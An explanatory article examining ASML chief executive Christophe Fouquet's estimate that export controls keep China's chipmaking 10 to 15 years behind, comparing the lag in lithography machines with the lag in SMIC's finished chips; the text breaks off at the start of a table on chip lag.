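# Christophe Fouquet's 2024 estimate that export controls keep China's chipmaking 10 to 15 years behind

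## What Fouquet said and what it could mean

In December 2024 Christophe Fouquet, chief executive of the Dutch company ASML, told the Dutch newspaper NRC that China would be 10 to 15 years behind the West in chipmaking because it cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and EUV is the most advanced form of the technique. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and it has never shipped one to China. Fouquet's estimate could mean several things, because it is a single sentence and most readers outside the Netherlands know it second-hand.

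The English wording comes from Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind in chipmaking*, which labelled it a machine translation. Fouquet said that with EUV exports banned, China "will lag 10 to 15 years behind the West", and added, "That really has an effect." Dutch often uses the present tense for the future, so "will lag" may stand for something closer to "lags". The Taiwanese market-research firm TrendForce also summarised his remarks, by way of the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, in *U.S. EUV Export Ban Causes China's Chip-Making to Lag* (2024). Its summary gives the same number and also reports Fouquet's view that the ban works.

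Much of what later articles attribute to Fouquet is not his. The Tom's Hardware reporter, Anton Shilov, opened by calling the progress of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and its customer Huawei "pretty impressive", and put the two companies 10 to 15 years behind Intel, TSMC and Samsung. The translated quotation from Fouquet names none of the five. Shilov also wrote, as his own statement, that SMIC could not match TSMC's processes at a competitive cost without EUV. Within days, other articles had attributed both remarks to Fouquet. PhoneArena's *CEO of chip company reveals how far behind China's chip making capabilities* says he praised SMIC and Huawei, and *ASML CEO Says China Lags 10 to 15 Years Behind in Chipmaking* (2024), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, repeats Shilov's sentence about cost and adds "he explained". Fouquet can safely be credited only with the claim that export controls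 keep China 10 to 15 years behind "the West", which is itself a loose term because two of the three leading chipmakers are Taiwanese and South Korean.

### Lithography, DUV and EUV

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. For each layer, the chipmaker coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and the lithography machine projects a pattern onto it, a step called an exposure. Other tools then etch the pattern into the material below. Fouquet told the investment trust Scottish Mortgage (2026), an ASML shareholder, that a chip can need several dozen exposures and sometimes several hundred. Leading chipmakers use EUV for the few layers with the finest features. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the rest, and ASML ships far more of them than EUV machines. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* puts the price of an advanced DUV system at close to $90 million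 and an EUV system at more than $200 million.

The two kinds of machine differ mainly in the wavelength of their light. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), and the shorter the wavelength, the smaller the feature a machine can print, as Fouquet put it in Norges Bank Investment Management's *HIGHLIGHTS* (2025), a podcast by the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The exact relation is the resolution formula of optics:

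smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a regular pattern. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as mask design and illumination angle. Engineers have lowered k1 over the years, but it cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure.

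The most advanced DUV machines, called immersion DUV, use 193 nm light and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The water raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, which no lens working in air can reach. With k1 at about 0.28, the smallest half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 40 nm. Standard EUV machines use 13.5 nm light but have an aperture of only 0.33. With k1 at about 0.32, their smallest half-pitch is 0.32 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33, or about 13 nm. This is only about a third of the DUV figure, although the wavelength is 14 times shorter, because EUV optics gather light from a much narrower cone. ASML's newest EUV machines, called high-NA, raise the aperture to 0.55, which reduces the half-pitch to about 8 nm at the same k1.

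A chipmaker without EUV can get below 40 nanometres, the single-exposure limit of an immersion DUV machine, by multi-patterning, which builds one fine pattern through several printing or etching steps. Two interleaved exposures can in the ideal case halve the distance between lines, and further steps can halve it again. Each added step takes time and adds expense. It also has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, so the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, tends to fall. Shilov notes that one ASML immersion model, the NXT:2000i, is good enough for 7 nm and even 5 nm-class chips.

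Those last figures are names of process nodes, meaning generations of manufacturing technology. The names once matched a real dimension, but they are now labels that each company applies to its own processes, and nothing on a "7 nm" chip has to measure 7 nm. Transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre, is a better basis for comparison. Taiwan's TSMC is the leading foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Samsung and Intel are the other two companies near the front. SMIC is China's largest foundry and, by PhoneArena's ranking, the third largest in the world. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, designs advanced chips and relies on SMIC to produce them because US sanctions cut it off from foreign foundries. SMIC already makes 7 nm-class chips for Huawei using only DUV machines, which is the main reason Fouquet's number is hard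 to interpret.

### How the Netherlands came to withhold the machines

EUV equipment is on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty states on exports with both civilian and military uses, so ASML needs a Dutch licence to export it. The Dutch government approved a licence for China in 2018, according to *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* (van der Lugt, 2024). The United States then pressed the Dutch to reconsider. SMIC had reportedly ordered one machine, but the Netherlands withheld the licence from 2019 and ASML never delivered the machine.

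The ban was legally a Dutch decision, although Fortune (2024) described it as US rules imposed in 2019 and TrendForce's headline also refers to a US ban. Lawrence Burns, the investment manager who interviewed Fouquet for Scottish Mortgage, gave the fairest short summary when he said that the Dutch government blocks the sales at Washington's request.

Restrictions on DUV machines followed several years later. In January 2023 the United States was close to a deal with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict them, Fortune (2023) reported. In March the Dutch government announced a licensing requirement in a letter that, according to TechYes, named neither China nor ASML. The Dutch controls took effect in January 2024 and covered the NXT:2000i and later immersion models. The United States handled licences for two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, until the Netherlands took over on 7 September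 2024.

By the time Fouquet spoke to NRC, China had been without access to EUV for about five years and under Dutch licensing of immersion DUV for less than one. Chinese chipmakers already owned many immersion machines, and the US government wanted ASML to stop servicing them. Fouquet told NRC that he disagreed, saying that if ASML's engineers left, Chinese firms would maintain the machines themselves and sensitive information could leak.

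### His statements from 2024 to 2026

Fouquet had given a similar estimate before the NRC one. In July 2024, a few months into the job, he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that China was a decade behind and would struggle to recreate EUV (Fortune, 2024). He also defended China's output of older, simpler chips, saying that the world needs them. In September he told an investor conference in New York that the US campaign had become more "economically motivated" and that existing restrictions were already slowing Chinese advances (Sterling, 2024, *ASML CEO*). A month later, in London, he said he would welcome "a more rational discussion" of the curbs (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML CEO sets heart on more assertive EU*).

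In December 2024, Fouquet put the gap at 10 to 15 years. Nothing happened to Chinese chipmaking between July and December that would have set it back by up to five years. Both numbers are probably round figures from the same rough judgement rather than the results of a calculation. ASML has not published a method for either.

The range appeared again in February 2025, in the headline of DIGITIMES Asia's *ASML CEO signals US advantage as China faces 10~15 year gap*, an article about Fouquet's appearance on the Norwegian fund's podcast. The conversation was in English, so if the headline accurately reflects what he said, the number at least is not a machine translation error.

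By May 2026 Fouquet was talking in terms of product generations. In TechCrunch's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet* he endorsed an argument by Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, that a company can keep its technological advantage by maintaining a "generation gap" in what it sells to China. He said ASML still ships China a tool that it first shipped in 2015. As printed, his next lines give Nvidia a gap of roughly eight generations and ASML a gap of two or three. His argument only works if those figures are reversed, because he had just said that Nvidia sells chips "a few generations back" and he went on to argue that the rules for ASML have room to relax. Two reports from November 2026 support this reading. HardverFokusz's *ASML* (2026), from Hungary, counts eight generations of lithography since the newest machines China may buy, which it dates to 2013. A Chinese report counts eight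 since 2015.

That Chinese report is also the only evidence that Fouquet has recently repeated his estimate. He spoke in late November 2026 to *Future Proof*, a programme of the news organisation Semafor. On the Chinese portal Phoenix, 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026) reports him saying there that China's advanced chip technology is still about 10 to 15 years behind because it lacks EUV, and that DUV with multi-patterning can make some advanced chips, but with more steps, higher costs and lower yield. Other accounts of the interview lack this estimate. 凤凰网's *阿斯麦CEO耍心机：出口老一代的，中国就不加速创新* (2026) quotes him directly and at more length, on the danger of driving a country to despair and so making it double or triple its efforts. 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉* (2026) gives a similar number, but for the *equipment* that ASML wants to go on selling China, which is more than ten years behind the frontier.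 A design from 2015 was eleven years old by then. A reporter could easily have mistaken the age of the machines for the lag of the country, or filled in the well-known figure from 2024. Fouquet may well have repeated his estimate, but the December 2024 statement is the more reliable source.

### A lag, a date or an effect of the ban

If the estimate describes China's present lag, it puts China at the end of 2024 level with the leaders of 2009 to 2014. This is reasonable for machines, since immersion DUV was the best equipment in volume production anywhere in those years. It looks wrong for chips, because no foundry was producing 7 nm-class chips in 2014 and SMIC was doing so by 2023.

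If Fouquet meant that China needs 10 to 15 years to catch up, his December 2024 estimate implies that it will do so between 2034 and 2039. The same estimate made in November 2026 would imply 2036 to 2041. That would mean either that China had come no closer to catching up in those two years or that the estimate never described the time remaining.

A lag is easy to confuse with the time needed to catch up because the two can be equal. Suppose China is L years behind and advances r times as fast as the leaders. It then reaches today's frontier after L ÷ r years. Because the leaders also keep advancing, it draws level with them only after L ÷ (r − 1) years, and never if r is 1 or less. A country 12 years behind and moving at one and a half times the leaders' pace would match today's best in 8 years and catch up fully in 24. Fouquet specified neither a pace nor a target. His lag of 10 to 15 years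 would mean catching up between 2034 and 2039 if China keeps pace with the leaders and the target is the technology of 2024, or if China moves twice as fast and the target is full parity.

Fouquet also attributed the lag to the ban, which was then about five years old. If access to EUV would only have kept the lag from growing, the ban can have added at most five years, and the other five to ten must predate it. The ban can explain the whole lag only if China would have closed most of its earlier lag by buying machines, which is possible, or if Fouquet was including delays still to come. TrendForce's paraphrase, that the ban "would cause" the lag, fits the second assumption.

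Others have used the same range for different things. Shilov wrote that Huawei and its partners would need 10 to 15 years "at best" to build their own EUV industry. Burns, speaking without Fouquet after the Scottish Mortgage interview, cited people in the industry who think a rival given an EUV machine would need 10 to 15 years to reverse-engineer it. Both are estimates of how long it would take to develop a tool, and they don't depend on how advanced SMIC's chips are.

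Fouquet's other remarks suggest that he meant China's present lag. The Handelsblatt remark and the disputed one from November 2026 both describe where China stood at the time. The NRC sentence most naturally means that China is 10 to 15 years behind and that lack of EUV keeps it there. On that reading, the estimate doesn't predict when China might catch up. He seems to have been thinking more of machines than of chips, though he said only "China".

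### What ASML gains from the number, and what it knows

China is a large market for ASML. According to HardverFokusz, it accounted for 49% of ASML's system revenue in the first half of 2024 and 41% over the whole year, then 33% of revenue in 2025. ASML expects about 20% for 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). Total revenue is expected to grow, however, and 20% of the €36 to 40 billion that ASML was forecasting by mid-2026 is still between €7 and 8 billion. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

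A large gap helps ASML argue against such measures. If the EUV ban alone holds China back by more than a decade, governments have little reason to block its DUV sales too. A large gap also reassures investors that no Chinese rival is close to catching up, and Fouquet gave two of these interviews to shareholders. The Norwegian fund said it owned 2.6% of the company.

However, Fouquet's interests do not all favor a high estimate. He also regularly argues that harsh controls breed competitors, and he told Scottish Mortgage that a blocked country will "double-up, triple-up on its effort" to develop its own version. That warning is more persuasive the closer China is to succeeding, so a lobbyist who cared only about the warning would have chosen a smaller number. It is also not obviously in ASML's interest to praise the EUV ban as effective, since the ban costs it sales. These are reasons to treat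 the figure as a sincere but convenient estimate from an interested party.

He also has knowledge that no outside analyst can match. He told TechCrunch that ASML spent about 20 years on the EUV light source alone, and the company tracks every machine it has sold. According to 凤凰网, a list ASML supplied to answer American suspicions shows 314 EUV machines in operation, 26 retired and none in mainland China. ASML's engineers service DUV machines inside Chinese factories, so the company has some idea of how its customers there use them.

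ASML knows much less about Chinese attempts to build rival machines. It barred its staff in China from EUV technology when the restrictions began, and Chinese toolmakers have every reason to hide their work from the company they hope to replace. TechCrunch asked Fouquet about reports of a Chinese prototype, which said that former ASML engineers in China had partly reverse-engineered EUV. He replied that the facts pointed to "very little, if any, progress at all", because China has no ASML EUV machine to copy and nobody whom ASML trained on one. This is good evidence about what has leaked from ASML, but weaker evidence about what Chinese laboratories have built themselves.

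## The case for 10 to 15 years, based on the machines

ASML's history is the best support for Fouquet's figure. The company began work on EUV in 1997, and chipmakers first used it for volume production in 2019. A newcomer that needed close to 22 years would stay far behind for a long time. Most estimates based on lithography machines are at least as high as Fouquet's.

### Why an EUV machine is hard to copy

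*Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), an ASML history of the project, describes how the machine produces EUV light. A laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, twice per droplet, and turns them into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. The plasma gives off the light, along with debris that can dirty the mirror that collects it. Power was the hardest part. A machine needs a source of about 250 watts to process 125 wafers an hour, and ASML missed its own power targets for years before it reached that level.

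Most of that light never reaches the wafer. Glass absorbs EUV, so the machine steers the light with mirrors, and even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of what hits it. After ten mirrors, a little under 3% of the light is left (0.7 to the tenth power). The mirrors also have to be accurate to less than a nanometre, because any error in their shape blurs the pattern. The German optics company Zeiss makes them for ASML.

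Air absorbs EUV light, so the whole light path has to be in a vacuum. Many ordinary materials release gas in a vacuum and can contaminate the optics, so ASML had to reconsider which materials it used and how it cleaned the parts. Inside the vacuum, one moving stage carries the mask (the plate that holds the circuit pattern) and another carries the wafer. Both stages start and stop constantly, yet they must place each layer within a few nanometres of the last.

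All of this has to run together at production speed, day after day. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the number of components in the machine at more than 100,000 and the number of ASML's suppliers at 5,100. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years.

### ASML's timetable

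| Year | Milestone | Years before volume use |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | ASML starts its EUV programme | 22 |
| 2001 | ASML commits to EUV and assigns a small team to build a prototype | 18 |
| 2006 | ASML ships two demonstration machines to research centres in Belgium and New York State | 13 |
| 2008 | The New York centre makes the first full-field test chips | 11 |
| 2010 | ASML ships the first pre-production machine, to Samsung | 9 |
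| 2013 | ASML ships the first production machine | 6 |
| 2019 | Chipmakers use EUV in volume, and the first phones with EUV-made chips go on sale | 0 |

The main dates are well supported. ASML (2006) announced the two demonstration machines on 29 August that year, and its annual report, *A 20-year dream becomes reality*, gives 2019 as the start of high-volume manufacturing. The Dutch trade publication Bits&Chips gives the same dates for the 2001 decision, the first shipments and volume use.

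EUV machines could print years before chipmakers could use them in volume. In September 2008, ASML announced that it had finished designing the production system and had five orders (ASML, 2008), but volume use was still 11 years away. According to slides that Stoeldraijer (2009) presented for ASML, the demonstration machine printed 5 wafers an hour, and ASML planned to reach 60 in 2010 and 125 in 2012. ASML shipped the machine planned for 125 wafers an hour in 2013, but its light source was still too weak for that speed. Hofman explains that chipmakers then needed a generation or two of their own processes to learn how to use EUV, because the masks, light-sensitive films and design software all had to change with it. Jos Benschop, who led the programme from the start, later admitted having once predicted volume production for 2006.

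### Estimates that agree with Fouquet or exceed him

Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS found Chinese patents on light sources and laser subsystems about as mature as ASML's technology was in 2004, 15 years before it mass-produced EUV machines, TNW reported. They treated a surge in Chinese patenting as a key sign of maturity, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). They expect no viable Chinese EUV machine within a decade, but volume production of immersion DUV machines within two to five years.

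If Chinese toolmakers in 2026 are where ASML was in 2004, their machine lag, meaning how many years after ASML they reach the same stage of development, is 22 years. That is well above Fouquet's range. The time left until volume EUV production is shorter, because ASML reached it 15 years after 2004. At the same pace, China would reach it in 2041. At one and a half times that pace it would need 10 years, and at twice the pace seven and a half. UBS's forecast of nothing viable within a decade therefore implies that China will move at most about one and a half times as fast as ASML did.

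Even then, China would only have caught up to where ASML was in 2019. ASML has since begun selling its high-NA machines. Goldman Sachs analysts Duval, Jakhar and Saunders expected these to remain extremely difficult to replicate for at least another 10 to 20 years.

Patents are an indirect measure of China's progress. Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after filing, companies keep their most sensitive methods secret, and a classified project has good reason not to file. Each of these makes China look further behind than it is. Other factors make it look closer than it is. Chinese institutes have long had incentives to file patents of little value, and a good light source is only part of a machine. China seems to be weaker in mirrors, which were not the focus of UBS's comparison.

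Frank Rohmund heads the semiconductor business at Zeiss, which makes those mirrors. He told Bloomberg TV in September 2026 that 15 years was a reasonable estimate, according to Kwon (2026), in *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과"*. He also said that the speed of China's progress is hard to judge. Kwon's Korean report describes the 15 years as the time China needs to develop its own EUV machine, while a German report, *EUV-Lithografie-Technologie* (2026), describes them as how far behind China is now. Fouquet's estimate has the same ambiguity. Rohmund is also not independent of ASML, which owns 24.9% of the Zeiss unit that makes the optics and is the only buyer of that unit's EUV components.

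In 2025, Goldman Sachs put Chinese lithography companies at least 20 years behind, because their machines were at the 65 nm stage and ASML had needed 20 years and $40 billion to get from there to below 3 nm (Zafar, *Goldman Sachs*). The bank treated the best machine China openly sold as the best it had. Tom's Hardware considered 20 years fair for the dry DUV machine listed on the website of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest lithography company, but pointed out that SMEE and its Huawei-backed rival SiCarrier had both developed immersion machines for 28 nm-class chips. Zafar's *China Might Be 15 Years Behind US, ASML In Chipmaking* gives a figure of about 15 years, based on a 2024 Chinese government document describing a domestic DUV scanner.

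The AI Futures Project explains its calculation most fully. It counted 23 years from the start of industrial EUV development in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production with EUV in 2020. Adding 23 years to two possible starting dates for China, 2015 and 2021, gives commercial EUV between 2038 and 2044. The group also matched China's best prototype of 2025 to ASML's machines of 2006 or 2008, which gives 2037 to 2039. Both methods rely on one example, ASML, and the group offers the dates only as a starting point for a forecast.

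### The Shenzhen prototype

The main evidence that Fouquet's estimate is too high is a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret government project completed the machine in early 2025. It was nearly finished when Fouquet spoke to NRC. Two people with knowledge of the project said former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers.

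The Chinese prototype generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. It filled nearly a whole factory floor because the team had enlarged it to get more power, while an ASML machine is about the size of a school bus. The optics were the weakest part because the project could not get mirrors like those from Zeiss. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

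Trivium China's *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025) treated the achievement as only a light source, and a difficult first step. Reuters's sources described somewhat more progress, saying that a state institute in Changchun had brought the light into the prototype's optical system. Their account also weakens Fouquet's later claim that China has nobody whom ASML trained on EUV. One recruit to Chinese research was Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, whose team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. A patent count includes work like Lin's but would probably miss much of the work in Shenzhen, where some engineers use false names.

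China's lag depends on which ASML machine its prototype resembles. Reuters dates ASML's first working prototype to 2001, but according to ASML's history, a team only started work that year and the first machines shipped in 2006. The later date is better supported, and it puts China 19 years behind in 2025.

The targets of 2028 and 2030 are harder to place because "working chips" could mean either test chips or chips good enough to sell. An ASML machine in New York State made test chips in 2008, which would put China 20 to 22 years behind. If the chips must be good enough to sell, the comparison is with 2019 and the lag would be 9 to 11 years. A few test chips are the more natural aim for a prototype that had not printed any. ASML made test chips less than two years after shipping its demonstration machine, while the Shenzhen project has allowed three to five years.

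### The machines China is now making

China's immersion DUV machines are much closer to everyday use. In July 2026, Potkin's Reuters report *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that had absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of SiCarrier. Aishengna planned about five machines for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. SMIC, which had reportedly already tested a Yuliangsheng prototype, was among the first customers. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and that the programme had moved to trials in chip plants.

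*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares five machines a year with ASML's 130. JP Morgan analysts told investors that yield, accuracy, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers are what count in a factory, Potkin reported. ASML expected to ship 20 to 25 immersion machines in 2006, so even if Aishengna kept to its plan, it would reach that volume 21 years later. Still, a working immersion machine is an advance on the 65 nm stage where Goldman Sachs had placed China a year earlier.

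Langdao Silex, a Chinese start-up founded in 2024, also exhibited a prototype EUV light source in Shanghai in October 2026. The company says 90% of the components are Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Its product page lists more than 15 watts of EUV power and more than 100 hours of continuous running, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). Exhibition staff said mass production was three to five years away. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) names power and long-term stability as the obstacles.

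Fifteen watts is about a seventeenth of the 250 that ASML needed. If speed rose in proportion to power, it would be enough for 7 or 8 wafers an hour, slightly more than ASML's demonstration machine of 2006. This is a rough calculation, and a light source is only one part of a lithography machine. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist, told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that a Korean company could describe its own EUV source for inspection equipment in equally grand terms. Ahn suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Experts in Jo's article doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade.

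### Whether a follower moves faster

These comparisons all assume that China will repeat ASML's history at about ASML's speed, but there are good reasons to expect it to go faster. ASML didn't know whether EUV would ever work commercially, and it tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before it settled on tin. A follower knows that EUV works and can start with tin. Reuters quotes Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, who thinks a Chinese machine is technically feasible and that the only question is when.

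China also has people and parts that ASML lacked at the same stage. Insiders at the Shenzhen project said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The project buys second-hand components through intermediaries and strips older ASML machines. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and rebuild parts of EUV and DUV machines. The AI Futures Project also notes that ASML's suppliers needed a business case before they invested, while China's can rely on the state, whose main chip fund is deploying $48 billion in its third phase. The group thinks AI could speed up the software and simulation work too, though it finds the size of the speedup very hard to estimate.

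These advantages help most in the early stages, when engineers are looking for a design that works. ASML had such a design by 2008 and spent the next 11 years making it powerful, reliable and cheap enough to use. It learned much of how to do this by running wafers in the factories of TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and China's chipmakers have less experience to offer. They have also been reluctant to use domestic lithography machines while they could still get ASML's. Second-hand parts are enough for a prototype but not for a production line. Chinese producers have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive films that DUV machines need, and Chinese research on the EUV versions has barely begun.

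The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon both failed to commercialize EUV, even though they had decades of experience in lithography, far more than any Chinese company.

The dates so far don't show China gaining much ground. ASML shipped its first machine using 248 nm light, an early form of DUV, in 1991, and SMEE produced one in 2011. That 20-year lag is close to the 19-year lag for an EUV prototype and the 21-year lag for making about 20 immersion machines a year. A steady lag means China has been moving at roughly ASML's speed.

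The record may understate what China can do now, because for most of that time its chipmakers could buy better machines from ASML, and the intensive effort began only around 2019. The Shenzhen project took six years to reach a prototype. ASML took five years if the count starts with the decision of 2001, or nine if it starts in 1997, in which case China is moving one and a half times as fast as ASML did.

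ASML took 13 years to go from its first demonstration EUV machines to volume production. If China takes as long from its 2025 prototype, it will reach volume production in 2038. If it moves one and a half times as fast, it will do so in about 2034. Those dates are 10 to 14 years after Fouquet's interview with NRC, so his estimate is about right for the time China needs to reach volume EUV production, but several years too low as a measure of how far behind China's toolmakers are today.

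## The case for about five years, based on the chips

SMIC can make advanced chips without a Chinese lithography machine because it already owns immersion DUV machines from ASML. It has used them to make chips for Huawei's phones on two 7 nm-class processes. The chips from each process reached the phones about five years after TSMC began volume production on a comparable one. Measured by finished chips, China's lag is much shorter than the 10 to 15 years Fouquet estimated.

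### From the Kirin 9000S to the Kirin 9030

TSMC used to make the Kirin phone processors that Huawei designed. Huawei was the only customer for N7+, TSMC's first process to use EUV, and was among the first customers, along with Apple, for the 5 nm-class N5, according to Ahmad and Wagner (2026) in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, a report from the American research firm SemiAnalysis. US export controls ended this arrangement in late 2020, and Huawei's flagship phones had to use 4G-only chips from Qualcomm.

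In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro with a new processor, the Kirin 9000S, made by SMIC on its N+2 process. SMIC was already shipping chips made on an earlier 7 nm-class process, N+1, by 2022, but N+2 let Huawei return to making flagship phones with its own chips. N+2 is reportedly a close copy of TSMC's N7, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. SMIC used it for two more Kirin processors before moving to N+3 for the Kirin 9030, which appeared in the Mate 80 in November 2025. SMIC reached N+3 with equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node*.

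These are mass-market products. Huawei says it has shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*.

No SMIC process newer than N+3 had turned up in a product by early December 2026. Huawei's newest processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, came out in September 2026 and appears to combine an N+3 layer with an N+2 layer. Two days before the Mate 90 phones launched on 1 October, Huawei's consumer chief Richard Yu told reporters that China's advanced chipmaking still relies on DUV, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026).

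### What the teardowns found

SMIC publishes almost nothing about these processes, so outsiders have to buy the phones and cut the chips open. The Canadian firm TechInsights did this first with the Kirin 9030. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology, with meaningfully higher density than N+2 but "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, the firm's *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) gave a more favorable assessment, describing N+3 performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology". The firm's later and more detailed study, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, reconstructs the process layer by layer, including the full set of lithography masks, and repeats the original finding that N+3 falls well short of 5 nm.

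TechInsights sells its detailed measurements to subscribers, so the best public numbers come from Ahmad and Wagner. They sliced through a Kirin 9030 and photographed the cross-sections with a transmission electron microscope, which can resolve features smaller than a nanometre. They did the same to a MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6, its improved 7 nm-class process. The comparison is between the manufacturing processes, not the chips, which are very different products. TSMC could use EUV for N6, while SMIC had only DUV.

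They calculated density from the size of the standard cells, the small blocks of transistors that designers repeat across a chip to build its logic. The formula weights a simple logic gate at 60% and a larger circuit that stores one bit at 40%. The result was 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for SMIC's N+3 and 107.7 million for TSMC's N6. Both processes place transistor gates 57 nm apart, but SMIC's cells are 228 nm high and TSMC's are 240 nm. The difference in height accounts for SMIC's entire lead, since 107.7 × 240 ÷ 228 is 113.4.

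The same measurements show that the distance between gates and the height of the cells both shrank by about 9.5% from N+2 to N+3. Together these changes reduce the area of a cell by 18%, which puts N+2 at roughly 93 million transistors per square millimetre. When TechInsights published its first results, Tom's Hardware wrongly inferred that the basic dimensions of the transistors had hardly changed since N+2 and that SMIC had gained density mainly in the wiring.

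Ahmad and Wagner put TSMC's N5 at about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, 22% denser than N+3. This fits TechInsights' finding and means N+3 belongs with TSMC's 7 nm family, even though people have described it as a 5 nm process. These figures describe the densest logic each process can make. The density of a real chip also depends on how much wiring it needs and how much of its area is memory.

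### How SMIC prints lines 32.5 nm apart

The finest wires in the Kirin 9030 have a pitch of 32.5 nm, meaning that each line starts 32.5 nm after the last. A single immersion DUV exposure is limited to a half-pitch of 40 nm, or a pitch of about 80 nm. Double patterning reduces the pitch to about 40 nm and quadruple patterning to about 20 nm, so SMIC needs quadruple patterning for these wires. A standard EUV machine can print a pitch of about 26 nm, so it could make the same pattern in one exposure.

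Quadruple patterning doesn't necessarily take four exposures. heise online writes that SMIC apparently exposes some layers up to four times, but the cross-sections suggest a method called self-aligned quadruple patterning:

1. The lithography machine prints temporary lines 130 nm apart, which is easy for immersion DUV.
2. The chipmaker coats these lines with a thin film and etches most of it away, leaving film only on their two sides.
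3. It removes the temporary lines. The strips of film remain, two for each original line and on average 65 nm apart.
4. It repeats the coating and etching on the strips, which doubles their number again and brings the average spacing down to 32.5 nm.

Extra masks then cut the lines to length. Small errors in the early steps carry over into the final widths, so lines made this way tend to be uneven. In the Kirin 9030, their widths alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm.

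SMIC is running its machines close to their limits. In the Kirin 9030, the next two layers of wiring have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, at the limit of double patterning, and several layers above them have pitches of 80 to 82 nm, at the limit of a single exposure. TSMC's N6 reaches nearly the same density with a minimum wiring pitch of about 40 nm, so none of its wiring needs quadruple patterning.

### Why N+3 is not ahead of Intel's 18A

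The 32.5 nm pitch attracted attention because it is smaller than the 36 nm pitch of the finest wires in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which Intel makes on 18A, its most advanced process. However, these wires only connect transistors inside a single cell. The density of a whole chip also depends on the layers above, the size of the cells and the space that power lines take up.

Intel has less need for tight wiring because 18A delivers power from the back of the wafer, which leaves the front free for signals. This "avoids aggressive frontside metal pitch scaling", according to Intel (2026), and makes blocks of logic 6 to 11% smaller. 18A can also space its wiring as tightly as 32 nm, but Panther Lake mostly uses larger, faster cells that don't require it. 18A also has a better kind of transistor, with a gate that surrounds the channel and so controls the current more precisely. Tom's Hardware's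 *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* gives this as one reason the two processes are not equal.

News reports disagree about how much denser Intel's 18A is than SMIC's N+3. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* puts N+3 38% behind 18A, while WireByte's *Huawei's SMIC Chip Outperforms Intel* (2026) puts 18A 38% ahead of N+3. If N+3 is 38% less dense, then 18A has 113.4 ÷ 0.62, or about 183 million transistors per square millimetre, and is 61% denser. If 18A is 38% denser, it has about 156 million.

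The teardown supports the larger lead. Ahmad and Wagner wrote that N+3 is 38% less dense than the high-density version of 18A. Elsewhere they put 18A's high-performance version, which is less dense, at about 164 million transistors per square millimeter. The high-density version can't have fewer than that, which rules out the figure of 156 million for it.

### The chip lag

| TSMC process | Volume production | Comparable SMIC process | First Huawei phone | Chip lag |
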